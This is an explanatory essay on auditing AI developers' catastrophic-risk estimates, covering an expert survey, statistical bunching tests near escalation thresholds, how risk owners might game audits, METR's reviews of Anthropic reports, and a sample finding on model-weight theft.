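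The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their estimates in October and November, after seeing the spread of answers and one another's anonymous reasons. A total of 214 experts completed all three rounds.

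On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. Their average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, falling to 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with those precautions, the average for each of the 24 risks was at least 5%.

These figures are far higher than those in the invented register, but they are hard to apply to one company. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the chance is constant, and it covers every AI developer. If the imaginary developer accounted for a tenth of the danger, its share would be about 0.5% a year. That equals its estimate for the biological attack but doesn't support it, because the tenth is a guess and the study's category also includes cyberattacks and weapons built by governments. The level of harm also differs, since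 the developer's top impact band starts at $1 billion, and losses of that size should be more common than losses of $100 billion.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, which left between 34 and 163 answers per risk, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that such experts may be less accurate than practised forecasters. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The study's averages can also hide disagreement, as the average of the ten workshop estimates for the payment shutdown did. The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was.

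An auditor can still use the study to question a developer's estimates. If a developer put every catastrophic risk at one in a million, its risk owners should be able to explain what the panel got wrong or why their company is so much safer. The study is more useful as a model of record-keeping, because its authors published the data and shared the experts' reasons between rounds.

### Bunching just below the line

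In the last test, auditors check the whole register for an unusual cluster of estimates just below a threshold and a gap just above it. Neither should appear if thresholds don't influence owners' estimates.

Economists use a similar check, called a density test, to see whether people adjust their figures around a cut-off, such as an income limit for a benefit. Researchers who study scientific publishing use a caliper test, counting how many published results fall just above and just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

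Suppose an auditor collects every entry with an impact rating of 5 and a likelihood between 4% and 6.25%, which is within a factor of 1.25 of the 5% line. There are 20, and 16 of them are below it. If each estimate were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 16 or more below would be the number of ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20, divided by all 2^20 possible arrangements:

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

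With only five estimates, four of them below the line, the proportion is the same but the evidence is much weaker:

(5 + 1) ÷ 32 ≈ 19%

The assumption that estimates are equally likely to fall on either side of the line is imperfect. Most registers probably contain more unlikely risks than likely ones, so honest estimates should fall below the line somewhat more often. If the true share below the line were 60%, the chance of 16 or more out of 20 falling there would be about 5%, nearly nine times the chance under an even split. People also like round numbers, and an estimate rounded to exactly 5% counts as above the line. And 20 estimates by the same security team may all reflect one opinion, so they may not be independent.

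Bunching can also mean that the threshold works. If the developer buys better locks and alarms until each risk drops below 5% and then stops spending, many risks will actually be at 4%. The auditor can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether new controls came before the lower estimates.

Most registers are too short for this test. If one entry in ten is close enough to the line, the developer needs about 200 entries to find 20, and few companies are likely to have 200 entries for catastrophes. Adding entries from earlier years doesn't help much if owners copied most of the estimates forward. The auditor also has to choose the band's width beforehand, since trying ten widths could raise the chance of a false alarm from 0.6% to as much as 6%.

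A change in the threshold provides a better test. If the company lowers the threshold from 5% to 3% and the cluster of estimates moves from 4% to 2.5% without new controls, honest estimation is a poor explanation for the shift. Even then, if the auditor expected ten estimates below the threshold and found 16, the threshold may have influenced roughly six of them, but the test can't show which six.

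### What a finding can say

Auditors should choose words that match what they have shown. METR judges each claim separately on whether the company gave enough information, whether its reasoning holds up and whether METR agrees. That is how it could accept Anthropic's rating and reject the argument for it. A finding about a likelihood needs the same separation:

| Wording | What the auditor needs to show |
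|---|---|
| Unsupported | The records don't justify the figure, whatever the true chance may be |
| Probably too low | Better evidence gives a higher figure |
| Shows signs of bias | Choices repeatedly lowered the score, or it fell without new evidence |
| Manipulated | Someone deliberately set the figure to keep the entry from the board |

Auditors will usually have enough evidence only to call an estimate unsupported. Guidance from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, acknowledges that auditors find it difficult to tell whether fraud or error caused a wrong estimate. Under ISA 540, a set of judgements can indicate possible bias even if each one is reasonable by itself, and such bias is fraudulent only if someone intended to mislead.

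False alarms are another reason for caution. Suppose 100 of 1,000 estimates near a threshold are threshold-driven, and the revision test flags 60% of those and 10% of the 900 honest ones. It would flag 60 threshold-driven estimates and 90 honest ones, so an auditor who called every flagged estimate "manipulated" would be wrong about at least 60% of them.

A finding of "unsupported" should have a consequence, because an owner might otherwise treat it as a technicality and live with it. If the evidence doesn't justify keeping a catastrophic entry below the escalation threshold, the entry should go to the board until it does. The company can do this without accusing anyone, and the owner gains nothing by leaving the evidence thin.

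### Owners who know the tests

A risk owner who has read about these tests can write 3% instead of 4.9%, which defeats the bunching test and makes the estimate look safely below the threshold. The owner can also discuss early drafts by phone, so that the register has no record of earlier estimates, or ask the security team to use the same figure in its budget.

Most of these moves make another test harder to pass. A 3% estimate, for example, is further from a blind panel's 7% and needs better evidence. Getting several departments to agree on a false figure involves more people, any of whom might tell the auditor. Controlling what the auditor sees is more dangerous. An owner who commissions four break-in tests and hands over only the most favorable result could pass the evidence trace, and could also mislead the experts if they get their evidence from the owner. The auditor should take the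 list of tests from the company's payment records, pick some entries at random and choose the experts personally.

### Access and independence

These checks depend on what the company lets the auditor see. METR began its 2025 review by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nothing in training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability the tests were meant to measure. It then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not repeat them. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency, which is encouraging, but one interview would not have stopped a company determined to mislead.

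Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the 2026 review of its automated-research section, and it could remove sensitive information from the review. It used neither power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A veto matters even when it isn't used, because outsiders can't know how many other reviews went unpublished.

METR prepared two versions of that review. One covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The other allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, so it mentions the miscounted survey answer only in an appendix. METR recommends the original version, which is sensible because someone who reads only the corrected report and the updated review could easily miss that the company made the mistake.

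Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, since a full description of a developer's security would help thieves, but an outside reviewer can still check the withheld text. In its review of the sabotage report, METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged whether the stated reasons for removing them were fair and whether the missing text affected any of its disagreements.

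An internal auditor can usually see more than an outsider, but works for the same company as the risk's owner. An outside firm may hesitate to criticise a client that chooses and pays it. Someone other than the executives should therefore be able to order an audit. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and says he would at least request one next time.

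### A finding on the theft of model weights

The imaginary developer's auditor has now run five of the tests on the theft entry. The finding could read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Entry | Theft of model weights: 4% a year, impact 5, score 10. Not sent to the board. |
| Finding | The 4% estimate is unsupported. The break-in tests are consistent with a likelihood anywhere from about 0.6% to 14% a year, and the entry goes to the board at 5%. |
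| Evidence | The owner counted two unfinished break-in attempts as stopped. The owner lowered the estimate from 8% six days after learning that a board review would delay a launch, and recorded no new evidence. The security team's April budget request uses 8%. Four of five outside experts, who did not know the threshold, gave figures above 5%, and the panel's median was 7%. |
| Limits | The audit did not establish the true likelihood or the owner's reason for the change. Only three entries are close to the threshold, which is too few to test for bunching. |
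| Owner's response | The owner says that alarms had slowed the testers so much that both unfinished attempts would have failed. The testers' report neither confirms nor contradicts this. |
| Action | The company sends the entry to the board this month, with the full range. The testers repeat the two unfinished attempts without a time limit by 30 June. The owner records a reason for every later change. |

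The auditor could reasonably add that the March revision shows signs of bias, but would need more evidence to call it manipulated. Suppose the auditor later found a message from the product team asking the owner to "get this under 5%". That would show what the product team wanted, but the owner might still have changed the figure because of the alarms. A second message, in which the owner agreed to find a way, would be much harder to reconcile with that explanation.
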